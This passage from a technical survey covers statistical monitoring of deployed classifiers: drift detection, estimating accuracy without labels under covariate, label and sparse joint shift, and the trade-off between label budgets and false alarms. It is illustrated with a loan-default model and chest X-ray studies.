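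### A perfect detector of the wrong thing

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector that flagged every foreign picture and no familiar ones. They could do this because they knew the source of every picture. They ran 54 tests, combining three sets of familiar pictures, nine kinds of foreign data for each, and two types of network. The foreign data were new classes, altered pictures, and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors).

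In most of the tests, this monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. The monitor did best with new classes, but still missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those tests. It missed more errors with altered pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that input monitoring misses depends heavily on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a model gets 5% of familiar inputs and all foreign inputs wrong. If a test contains 1,000 of each, a perfect detector of foreign inputs misses 50 of the model's 1,050 errors, or about 5%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, it misses 495 of 595 errors, or 83%. Benchmarks with many foreign pictures can therefore make input monitoring look far more effective than it would be for a lender that rarely receives a business loan application.

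Guérin and colleagues propose that monitors target the model's own errors instead. They define a model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly, and they would judge a monitor by how well it rejects all others. The detectors can stay the same, since only the test changes. When they compared six existing monitors by both standards, the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training cases, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar pictures.

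Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including cases that the model gets wrong. If the monitor is meant to catch errors, leaving those cases out may help slightly. Doing so raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, and 68% of its alarms were correct either way.

This is a better test for a monitor meant to prevent errors. It requires labels, but developers have those for their test data. The result applies only to the model tested, because a retrained model makes different mistakes.

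### Drift and performance measured together

In a stream of inputs, a high drift score does not necessarily predict a loss of performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple counterexample in which an input column is pure noise, so shifting it changes the data but should not make the model worse. Leest and colleagues cite earlier work reporting a weak correlation between input drift and loss of performance.

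Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest record in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*. They followed a model for detecting nine findings in chest X-rays, using 90,581 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. Their drift score combines changes in the images, the model's outputs, and data such as the patient's position. They compared each 30-day window with the last three months of 2019 and counted a score of 10 or more as drift. The table shows how often the AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its 2019 average.

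| Finding | Score below 10 | Score 10 or above | Main change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | much worse |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | better |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 91% | 39% | slightly better |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% | both directions |
| Fluid in the lungs | 85% | 81% | both directions |
| Air around the lung | 100% | 100% | unclear |

The score rose sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began in March 2020. Performance became less predictable for most findings but did not always get worse. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance.

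The monitor also pointed to a likely reason for the failure on enlarged hearts. The share of X-rays taken from front to back, which make the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%. In this case, a change in the inputs came with a real loss in performance.

However, the evidence effectively comes from one event, the pandemic. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days, and nearly all the high scores came after the pandemic started, so the date alone would have divided the windows in almost the same way.

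Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied the same event at a Canadian hospital system, using 239,235 chest X-rays and a model for 14 conditions. Their test detected the first COVID-19 wave, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. But averages can hide a problem. When they changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the averages changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual conditions changed more.

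A comparison of two hospitals shows that the size of a shift can be misleading. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model for detecting tumours in tissue images. They used images from three hospitals as the reference and images from two others, which had different scanners, as new data.

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
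|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy, compared with normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The larger Mahalanobis shift was at the hospital where the shift did no harm. The model's average confidence did move in the right direction, falling at the first hospital and rising at the second. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches from each hospital, but they tested only two hospitals.

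Drift has also been harmless in other fields. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud classifier on four later periods of 59,054 cases each. The inputs had shifted, but performance did not fall significantly in any period. The hospital model in the D3M study also kept its performance as the patients changed.

The answer can also depend on the measure of performance. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two hospitals. AUROC was stable over the years for all three, while calibration shifted for some.

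### Changes that cannot do harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separate three questions that a drift alarm tends not to distinguish: whether the data have changed, whether the change affects anything the model uses, and whether performance gets worse.

Their best test relies on a little algebra. The last layer of their chest X-ray model turns 1,024 features h into five logits,

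z = Wh + b.

Adding a change δ to the features leaves the logits the same if Wδ = 0. For example, with two features and a single logit z = 2h₁ − h₂, raising h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 2 does not change z. With 1,024 features and five logits, the features can change in 1,019 independent directions without altering any answer.

Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. A monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, while a monitor on the logits never did. The alarms correctly signalled that the features had changed, but they were irrelevant to the model's errors.

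They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, using ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at several strengths. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the logit monitor in 52%. To see whether the size of a monitor's signal predicted how much performance dropped, they fitted the relationship on one model and nine kinds of change, then tested it on another model and the remaining kind.

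When Badea and colleagues measured damage by the Brier score, neither feature signal did better than always predicting the average damage from the other kinds of change. Three signals based on outputs did better. A feature signal ranked best, however, when they measured damage by AUROC. These rankings may not carry over to a good model in a hospital, because the changes were artificial and both models fell short of the accuracy required in advance. The six harmless changes don't have this weakness, because the algebra holds for any model with such a last layer.

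The mixed evidence makes more sense if one separates the size of a change from its kind. Within one kind, such as brightness, a larger change usually hurts performance more. In the chemistry tests described earlier, greater distance from the training data was also associated with larger average errors. Across different kinds of change, the same score can accompany a large loss in performance, no loss or a gain. A lender therefore can't assume that the relation between drift and error it observed when freelancers arrived will hold for a new credit bureau.

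### Replies from defenders of input monitoring

Defenders can first reply that some detectors are meant to find new classes. A chest X-ray model has no label for a disease that appeared after its training, so any answer it gives about that disease is wrong. It may class the patient as healthy, for example. Guérin and colleagues agree that rejecting a new class is always correct. Jaziri and colleagues add that an operator should discard some unfamiliar inputs, such as corrupted data, but may want to learn from others. This reply gives detection a clear purpose, but the detector still has to work, and the earlier example of dogs among cats also involved a new class.

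They can also point to better features. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. However, some of that gain comes from networks whose pretraining data included the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures were drawn, so the pictures were new to the final task but not to the network.

The third reply, which is the first view's original argument about evidence, is the strongest. An unfamiliar input removes the grounds for trusting the model, even if the answer turns out to be right. Merkow and colleagues interpret a high drift score as a sign that nobody has established how well the model performs on such data. Kore and colleagues would use the alarm to decide when to pay for new labels.

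This treats the alarm as a reason to run a new test, which is reasonable. But a monitor that reacts to 97% of changes could keep the lender testing all the time, using up labels and staff time on harmless changes. Testing after an alarm also doesn't help with errors on familiar inputs. When the drift score of Merkow and colleagues was below 10, the AUROC for enlarged hearts was still outside its normal range in 29% of the windows.

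### What would settle the matter

For single inputs, the decisive test is to compare error rates on familiar and unfamiliar cases that have the same confidence. Suppose the loan model gives 90% confidence to 2,000 answers, half on familiar applications and half on unfamiliar ones. If it is wrong on about 10% of the familiar applications and 25% of the unfamiliar ones, unfamiliarity tells the lender something that confidence doesn't. If it is wrong on 10% of both, the anomaly score doesn't help the lender with these cases. The chemistry results give some reason to think the first view may be right here, since calibration was worse for molecules far from the training data.

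For streams, researchers would need to study many separate shifts at many organisations. They would set the performance measure and the tolerance beforehand, record the drift score before any outcomes arrive, and then obtain labels for a random sample from every period, including those without an alarm. As Badea and colleagues did, they should include changes that cannot affect the answers and test each score on kinds of change that were not used to fit it. A useful score would have to predict the loss better than a constant guess.

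The number of separate periods matters more than the number of cases. If none of 20 quiet periods contained a harmful shift, up to 14% of all quiet periods could still contain one, with 95% confidence. With 100 such periods, that limit would fall to 3%.

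## Can the error rate be known without labels?

Supporters of the second and third views disagree about whether a lender can trust an error rate estimated from unlabelled data. Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer, which is that no amount of unlabelled data can determine the error rate without some assumption about the shift.

Garg and colleagues proved this and showed what the assumption has to supply. Suppose the lender knows the reference data perfectly, both inputs and labels, and the exact mix of production inputs. Without assumptions about the model, it can determine the production accuracy if and only if it can determine P(Y|X) in production, the chance of each label given the input.

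A lender that knows P(Y|X) can calculate how often the model is wrong for each input and average these rates to get the overall error rate. If the lender can't determine P(Y|X), there are some classifiers whose error rate it can't determine either. For example, two versions of P(Y|X) might fit everything the lender knows but differ for some inputs. A classifier could answer "repay" wherever the first version gives default a higher chance than the second does, and "default" wherever it gives default a lower chance. This classifier would be wrong more often under the first version at all of these inputs, so the lender can't determine its error rate without knowing which version is true.

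Estimating the error of an arbitrary model is therefore as hard as building the best possible model. A lender that knew P(Y|X) in production could predict the most probable outcome for each application.

The problem arises with very ordinary models as well as with the classifier constructed for the proof, though a given real model might avoid it.

### A worked example

Suppose the input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 when x = 1 and 0.3 when x = 0. The model predicts x, so it is right 90% of the time when x = 1 and 70% of the time when x = 0, for an overall accuracy of 80%. In production, however, x = 1 in 70% of cases.

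Under covariate shift, the model is still right 90% of the time on one group of inputs and 70% of the time on the other. The first group makes up 70% of the inputs and the second 30%, so the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84%.

Under label shift, the typical inputs of each label stay the same. In the reference data, x = 1 in 75% of the cases with label 1 and in 12.5% of those with label 0. If π is the new share of label 1, then

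0.75π + 0.125(1 − π) = 0.7,

so π is 92%, up from 60%. The model is right in 75% of the cases with label 1 and 87.5% of those with label 0, and its accuracy is 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.875 = 76%.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases.

| | Reference | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, label 1 (right) | 450 | 630 | 690 |
| x = 1, label 0 (wrong) | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| x = 0, label 1 (wrong) | 150 | 90 | 230 |
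| x = 0, label 0 (right) | 350 | 210 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 76% |

The last two columns have the same unlabelled data, with 700 cases where x = 1 and 300 where x = 0, but the model's accuracy has risen by four points in one and fallen by four in the other. A lender with a tolerance of two points should keep the model in the first case and act in the second. If the model's confidences are calibrated on the reference data, their average gives an estimated accuracy of 84% in both cases.

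Garg and colleagues use a similar example with normally distributed inputs, but wrongly state that the two kinds of shift give different error rates for every classifier. The mistake comes from a term with the wrong sign in their derivation. Either kind of shift can give the higher error rate (a program that always answers 1 would score 72% under covariate shift and 92% under label shift), so with continuous inputs some classifiers in between have the same error rate under both. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this claim.

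Under concept shift, if the model is now correct with probability a when x = 1 and probability b when x = 0, its accuracy is 0.7a + 0.3b. This can be anything from 0% to 100%, because the unlabelled data put no limits on a and b. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a shift in which the inputs keep their distribution and a random share of the labels flips. If 10% flip, accuracy falls from the reference value of 80% to 74%, and no input or output monitor can detect it.

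### When the records change and the customers don't

In practice, the wrong assumption is often about the cause of the shift. Leest and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They measured its performance by F1 score and created three shifts. The first added more users who listen little, to imitate a change in behaviour. The second set the listening figures of a random half of users to zero, to imitate a failed join. The third combined both.

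They then estimated the F1 score without labels in two ways, by importance weighting and by optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each current user with a reference user so that the paired inputs are as close as possible overall, then gives the current user the reference user's label. The table shows each estimate's average distance from the true F1 score over 30 random draws.

| Shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
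|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting is almost exact when behaviour changes, because inactive users are as likely to leave as before. But after a failed join, many users with zero recorded activity are keen listeners. The method treats them like the inactive users in the reference data, so it greatly overestimates how many will leave. Optimal transport makes the opposite mistake because it assumes that only the records have changed. It gives people the labels of more active users when they are actually listening less. When both changes happen at once, each method does worse than assuming no change.

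Their remedy is to instrument the pipeline, meaning that the software records how it produced each input. The team can then find out which mechanism changed, at least for the parts that it instruments. For a failed join, the method works as follows:

1. Record for every row whether the join succeeded, and compare the failure rate in production with the rate in the reference data.
2. Reproduce the fault on the reference data. If the join now fails for half of the rows, blank out the same columns in a random half of the reference rows, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
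3. Reweight the reference rows to match the current population, using only columns that the fault did not touch, or only production rows where the join succeeded.
4. Run the model on the altered rows and compare its answers with the known labels, using the weights.

For other faults, the software records the age of a data snapshot or the version of a calculation. The team can also repeat the test with one fault repaired to see how much performance the repair would recover.

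Leest and colleagues tested this by adding simulated faults to real data that already contained population changes. Their results for the streaming service and LendingClub loans are below, given as average errors in percentage points (hundredths for F1).

| Data and measure | Fault | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, F1 | Missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
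| Streaming, F1 | Stale data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Streaming, F1 | Changed calculation | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Loans, accuracy | Missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Loans, accuracy | Changed calculation | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Loans, F1 | Missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loans, F1 | Changed calculation | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The new method is usually the most accurate, but its errors for the streaming service are still large. For the F1 score on loans, it does slightly worse than assuming no change. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers created the faults themselves and specified which ones were present. When they combined four faults and specified only some of them, the estimates improved with each additional fault specified. They didn't test what happens if a team identifies the wrong fault.

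In a simulated 12-week run on the streaming data, the method showed which fault to repair first in week 6. One join had failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a faulty table of payment types was doing more damage. However, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. That drop was already in the data before the faults were added, and its cause is unknown. An engineer can find a broken join in the logs, but the logs don't record whether customers behave differently from earlier customers with the same records.

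### Inputs with no reference cases

Even if P(Y|X) stays the same, methods such as PAPE fail for inputs with no counterpart in the reference data, as Białek and colleagues acknowledge. Inputs that are merely rare in the reference data can also lack support. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) counts an input as lacking support if its reference density is below a chosen minimum and it is at least as common in production as in the reference data. The reference data may contain a few such inputs, but too few to show how well the model performs on them.

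The damage depends on how many such inputs there are. Suppose the model's error is 10% on the applications that have counterparts in the reference data, and a share u has none. The lender knows nothing about the error on those, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall error is therefore

0.1 × (1 − u) at best and 0.1 × (1 − u) + u at worst.

If 2% of applications are of a new kind, the error rate is between 9.8% and 11.8%, which is within the lender's limit of 12%. If 5% are, the range is 9.5% to 14.5%, and the lender can't tell whether the error rate is over the limit.

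In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, new kinds of input clearly worsened the estimates. They used four image collections in which each broad class contains several narrower ones, as "dog" contains breeds. They trained a network on some of the narrower classes, then estimated its accuracy on altered pictures of either those classes or new ones. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of ATC, the most accurate method in the comparison.

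| Collection | Same narrow classes | New narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

A new outcome is even harder to handle than a new kind of input. Some loans may now turn out to be fraudulent, while the reference data contain only repayments and ordinary defaults. According to *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025), the lender then cannot determine either the share of fraudulent loans or their typical inputs without further assumptions.

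The overlap between reference and production inputs is also hard to measure. *ODD* (2025; the name is unrelated to vehicles' operational design domains) refines the disagreement bounds described earlier. It trains a classifier to tell reference from production inputs and gives less weight to disagreement where the two look alike. *ODD* acknowledges that this does not guarantee a good measure of overlap, and that a proper one would require density estimates, which are hard to obtain for inputs with many columns. Without a correction term, both its bound and the older one often overestimated accuracy. *ODD* suggests that the classifier may sometimes have found more overlap than there was.

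More reference data don't fully solve this problem. *Local Support Learning* (2026) shows that a classifier can separate its familiar examples from its artificial foreign ones without error and still accept a large region where no familiar input occurs. As in the proofs by Garov and Chaudhuri, limiting such mistakes requires information from outside the data.

### Sparse joint shift

Covariate shift and label shift are both strict assumptions, and researchers have looked for weaker ones that still determine the error rate. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) proposed one in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. Under sparse joint shift, the labels and a few input columns may change together in any way, but the other columns keep their distribution once those columns and the label are given:

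P(other columns | shifted columns, Y) stays the same.

If no columns shift, this assumption is the same as ordinary label shift. It also includes covariate shift if the change in the inputs comes from a few columns. In the paper's example, the share of customers who leave a company rises in some states and falls in others, while the leavers within each state look like earlier leavers from that state. Neither of the older assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, fits this case.

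The calculation is simple when the lender knows which column has shifted. If it is the type of employment, for example, the lender can solve the label-shift equation separately for each type. The rates in the second and third rows below come from the reference data, and the rest of the table needs no new labels.

| | Salaried | Freelance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current applicants | 70% | 30% |
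| Defaulters whom the model marks as defaulters | 60% | 70% |
| Repayers whom the model marks as defaulters | 20% | 30% |
| Current applicants marked as defaulters | 26% | 46% |
| Implied default rate | 15% | 40% |
| Implied error rate | 23% | 30% |

For freelancers, solving 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.46 gives a default rate π of 40%. The model misses 30% of the freelancers who default and wrongly flags 30% of those who repay, so its error rate for freelancers is 30%. Its overall error rate is 0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 25%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this method works for any set of known groups, as long as label shift holds within each.

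SEES, a program by Chen and colleagues, can be used without knowing which columns have shifted. It searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few columns, and that make the reference inputs match the production inputs, then uses these weights to compute the error. Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine a unique answer if, whichever few columns are treated as shifted, the remaining columns distinguish the outcomes well enough. This guarantee fails if more than half of the columns may shift.

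In one simulation, a new variant of COVID-19 affected older people more than younger people. In the reference data, 40% of tests were positive in both age groups. In the production data, 80% were positive among older people and 50% among younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. The SEES method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a method for label shift estimated 26.3 and one for covariate shift estimated 1.6.

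That simulation fits the assumption exactly, so the results on real shifts are more informative. On census data from different states and insurance data from different years, the two versions of SEES had typical errors of 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label-shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method. On the insurance data, the version of SEES with a mathematical guarantee did no better than the label-shift method (2.2 against 2.1). The published comparison doesn't test the assumption of no change as a baseline, so it is unclear how much a lender would gain over relying on its test result.

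*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) examines the theory and points out inconsistencies in the algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution. The analysis also requires that anything that occurs in production could have occurred in the reference data, so sparse joint shift doesn't help with business loans. And if the assumption allows every column to shift, it rules out no possible change. Other attempts to weaken the assumptions have the same difficulty. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) finds that factorizable joint shift is not much more general than covariate or label shift, but is still too general to be fully determined from unlabelled data.

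### How nearly the assumption has to hold

Those who estimate accuracy without labels can accept all of this and reply that the assumption only needs to hold approximately. A model's accuracy is the average of its chances of being right on each input. If none of those chances has changed by more than three percentage points, the accuracy estimated under covariate shift is off by at most three points. In the worked example, the lender could then report a range of 81% to 87% instead of 84%.

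They can also cite the census test described earlier, in which PAPE's estimates missed the true accuracy by about 0.9 points on average, although nobody had checked that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Garg and colleagues found average estimation errors below five points on most of their image and text collections, except those with new narrow classes.

This reply is good for ordinary conditions but weaker for the months when a lender most needs a warning, because a recession or a factory closure changes P(Y|X) and is rare in test data. The predicted default rates for LendingClub loans were off by 7 to 8 points after three years. The lender also needs a basis for the three-point limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which proves a similar impossibility result for prediction sets, notes that the labelled reference data and the production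 inputs do not determine how far such an assumption is from the truth. A lender can use past years as a guide, but it then assumes that the future will be no worse.

### Checks for a particular case

Unlabelled data can refute some assumptions. In the worked example, x = 1 in at most 75% of cases under label shift, even if every label is 1. If x = 1 in 80% of production cases, the equation gives a share of 108% for label 1, so label shift alone can't explain the data. The test becomes stricter with more columns, because the production inputs must be a mixture of the input distributions of the two labels. Unlabelled data can't refute covariate shift, the more popular assumption, because it allows any mix of inputs that the reference data cover.

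The lender can tell covariate shift from label shift with a few labels if it collects them where the two assumptions disagree most. When x = 0, the chance of label 1 is 30% under covariate shift and 77% under label shift. With 20 labelled cases where x = 0, the lender can choose label shift if 11 or more have label 1, and covariate shift otherwise. It would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whichever assumption is true. The lender would need about 400 labels to distinguish 84% accuracy from 76% equally reliably by counting errors in a random sample.

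The lender needs fewer labels because there are only two candidates. Twenty labels at x = 0 contain no information about x = 1, where a concept shift could have made the model much worse. If the lender can't rule that out, it needs labels from the whole range of production inputs. It may as well use those to measure the error directly, adding predicted labels to make the estimate more precise. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to labelled cases whose mix of inputs differs from production, but only under covariate shift.

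For its loan model, the lender could run the checks in this order:

1. Look at the pipeline logs for failed joins, stale tables and new versions. If there is a fault, repair it or reproduce it on the reference data before estimating anything.
2. Find the share of applications with few or no similar reference cases, and compute the best and worst error rate that this share allows. If the range crosses the limit of 12%, only labels for those applications can settle the question.
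3. Test the method on the past. Hide the outcomes of older loans, estimate the error for each quarter, and compare it with the true figure. The test should include a recession if the records go back far enough.
4. Collect six-month outcomes for a random sample of current loans from each risk group, and compare them with those of reference loans at the same age. If borrowers with the same inputs fall behind more often than before, covariate shift does not hold.

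The last check takes six months. It covers only applicants who got a loan, unless the lender also runs a random audit. Until it is complete, an estimate that passed the first three checks is a reasonable basis for small decisions, such as how many applications to refer to loan officers, but not for ignoring a rise in early defaults.

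## How early can a warning come, and how many false alarms does it cost?

A rise in early defaults may be the start of a harmful shift or just a bad month. If the lender acts at once, it risks a false alarm. It can demand stronger evidence from the loans it already has, but this lowers the detection rate along with the false-alarm rate. Waiting for more loans improves both rates, but if the shift is real, the lender makes more bad decisions in the meantime. Any monitor with a threshold faces this trade-off, whether it uses inputs, confidences, outcomes or preset limits.

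### How many labels a test needs

Suppose the lender counts the errors among n labelled loans and warns if their share passes a cut-off. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, it needs about

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

loans. Here z_α is 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a detection rate of 80%. The formula puts the cut-off z_α standard errors above the old error rate and z_β standard errors below the new one. For a rise from 10% to 15%, n is about 250 and the cut-off is 13.1%.

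The table compares a busy service, which gets 1,000 labels a week, with a quiet one that gets 25.

| Error rises from 10% to | Labels needed | Busy service | Quiet service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | half a day | 3 weeks |
| 15% | 250 | 2 days | 10 weeks |
| 12% | 1,470 | 1.5 weeks | 59 weeks |
| 11% | 5,730 | 6 weeks | over 4 years |

Detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many labels. With 100 settled loans a week, the lender needs about 15 weeks to detect a rise of two points. If it wants a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, it needs about 3,100 labels, or 31 weeks.

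These counts apply if the lender knows the normal error rate exactly, uses only loans from after the shift, and tests once. With the confidence sequences described earlier, the lender can check constantly but needs more labels.

Waiting for labels delays a warning further. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor with instant labels raised an alarm soon after the fall began. When labels arrived a month late, it raised none before the simulation ended, because the delay took up 18 of the 20 steps. The input monitors gave no reliable signal either.

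### When trouble is rare

Suppose that 1% of inputs are bad, and that a detector flags 95% of the bad inputs and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If 10% of inputs were bad, 68% of the detector's flags would be right.

A stricter threshold raises this figure but misses more bad inputs. The next table assumes that the anomaly scores of good and bad inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

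| Good inputs flagged | Bad inputs flagged | Flags per 10,000 inputs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 1,088 | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 590 | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 182 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 68 | 85% |

Moving from the second row to the third eliminates 396 false flags but lets through 12 more bad inputs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad input does.

The same arithmetic applies to whole batches. If one month in 50 contains a harmful shift, and a monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

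Default thresholds can produce false alarms much more than 5% of the time. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index exceeded its usual threshold of 0.2 on all 30 days. It exceeded the threshold on about 12 days with 150 records a day, and on none with 300. This is expected because, with ten bins and n records, the index averages about 9/n by chance alone, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.03 for 300.

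Maximum mean discrepancy gave very few false alarms in the same study, but it missed nearly every shift that Singh created by changing people's ages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did best, detecting up to 90% of the days with drift. These other results are less certain because Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

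A benchmark in which every stream contains a shift can miss false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore pairs each of 800 shifted streams with an unshifted one. The monitor raised an alarm on every shifted stream, but in 106 of the 800 pairs it either raised that alarm before the shift or also raised one on the unshifted stream.

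### Sequential detection without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to avoid the wait for labels without giving up control of false alarms. The group works at J.P. Morgan, a bank with the same late outcomes as the lender. They start from the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas and replace the true outcomes with a second model's predictions:

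1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict how large the first model's error will be.
2. On other labelled cases, choose one limit above which a true error counts as large, and another above which a predicted error gets a flag. Fewer than 20% of the flagged cases may have small errors. Among the pairs of limits that meet this requirement, take the pair that flags the greatest share of the large errors.
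3. In use, track the share of cases with a flag. Subtract the share that had a mistaken flag in the reference data, and a margin for chance. The result is a lower bound on the current share of large errors.
4. Warn when this bound exceeds the reference share of large errors, plus its own margin, by more than the tolerance.

For the loan model, a large error is a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of its answers on reference loans are wrong, and the second model flags 8% of the loans (7% with wrong answers and 1% with right ones). If the flagged share later rises to 14%, at least 14 − 1 = 13% of the answers are wrong, as long as mistaken flags have not become more common. With enough loans, this lower bound would exceed the lender's limit of 12%.

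That proviso is the condition for controlling false alarms. The share of cases that are flagged but have only a small error, averaged over the time since monitoring began, must not exceed its reference value. The condition fails if the second model starts to flag freelancers whom the loan model judges correctly. Even when the condition holds, it doesn't guarantee detection. After the factory closure, the workers' applications look the same, so the second model flags no more of them than before.

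The test is also slow to raise an alarm because its bound leaves out unflagged errors. In their main experiments, Amoukou and colleagues use a more sensitive version that compares the bound with the rate of flagged errors in the reference data (7% in the example) instead of the rate of all errors. The guarantee then covers only flagged errors. If flagged errors become more common while unflagged errors become rarer, the alarm can go off even though the total error rate has not changed.

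### What the experiments found

The largest set of experiments used data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Amoukou and colleagues removed most of one group from the training data so that the model would do badly on it, then put the group back during monitoring. The second models, which predict the first model's errors, explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in those errors. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

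This comparison is not entirely direct, because each method was judged by its own standard of harm. A shift counted as harmful for a method if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the new method's standard and 1,218 by the other's.

In a test on census data, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the shifts came from natural differences between states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of those shifts. The average alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began. Amoukou and colleagues counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

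They also compared the method with Detectron, the disagreement method described earlier. The health data contained no shift in the first 1,300 cases.

| Cases seen | Detectron: shifts detected | Detectron: alarms that were false | New method: shifts detected | New method: alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

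Neither method is better on both counts. A hospital that can easily check an alarm might prefer Detectron, and a bank that has to withdraw its model after an alarm might prefer the other method. However, Detectron raised false alarms on 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000 cases in which there was no shift. That rate is surprisingly high for a method designed as a statistical test, and may partly reflect how the comparison was set up.

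The condition on mistaken flags held in only about half of the tests. Where it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues consider this negligible, but they set the tolerance to zero in these tests. Only the margins for chance then keep the excess from causing a false alarm, and those margins shrink as the lender collects more data. A tolerance of two points would prevent false alarms from an excess this small, whatever the margins.

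### Later work on the condition

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, found a more serious failure in the bound by Amoukou and colleagues when they monitored the plain error rate on ImageNet photographs with increasing noise. The bound was extremely loose, and it became invalid late in the stream because the condition it relies on failed. It did much better on squared error, where its alarm came only slightly later than the alarm from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues' own method.

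Their replacement uses the model's own lack of confidence instead of a second model, and it needs a weaker condition. The share of mistaken flags can rise by no more than the share of cases with a large error and no flag. In the loan example, mistaken flags could rise from 1% to 4% if at least 3% of loans had wrong answers and no flag. The bound stays valid because it leaves out at least as many errors as the extra mistaken flags it counts.

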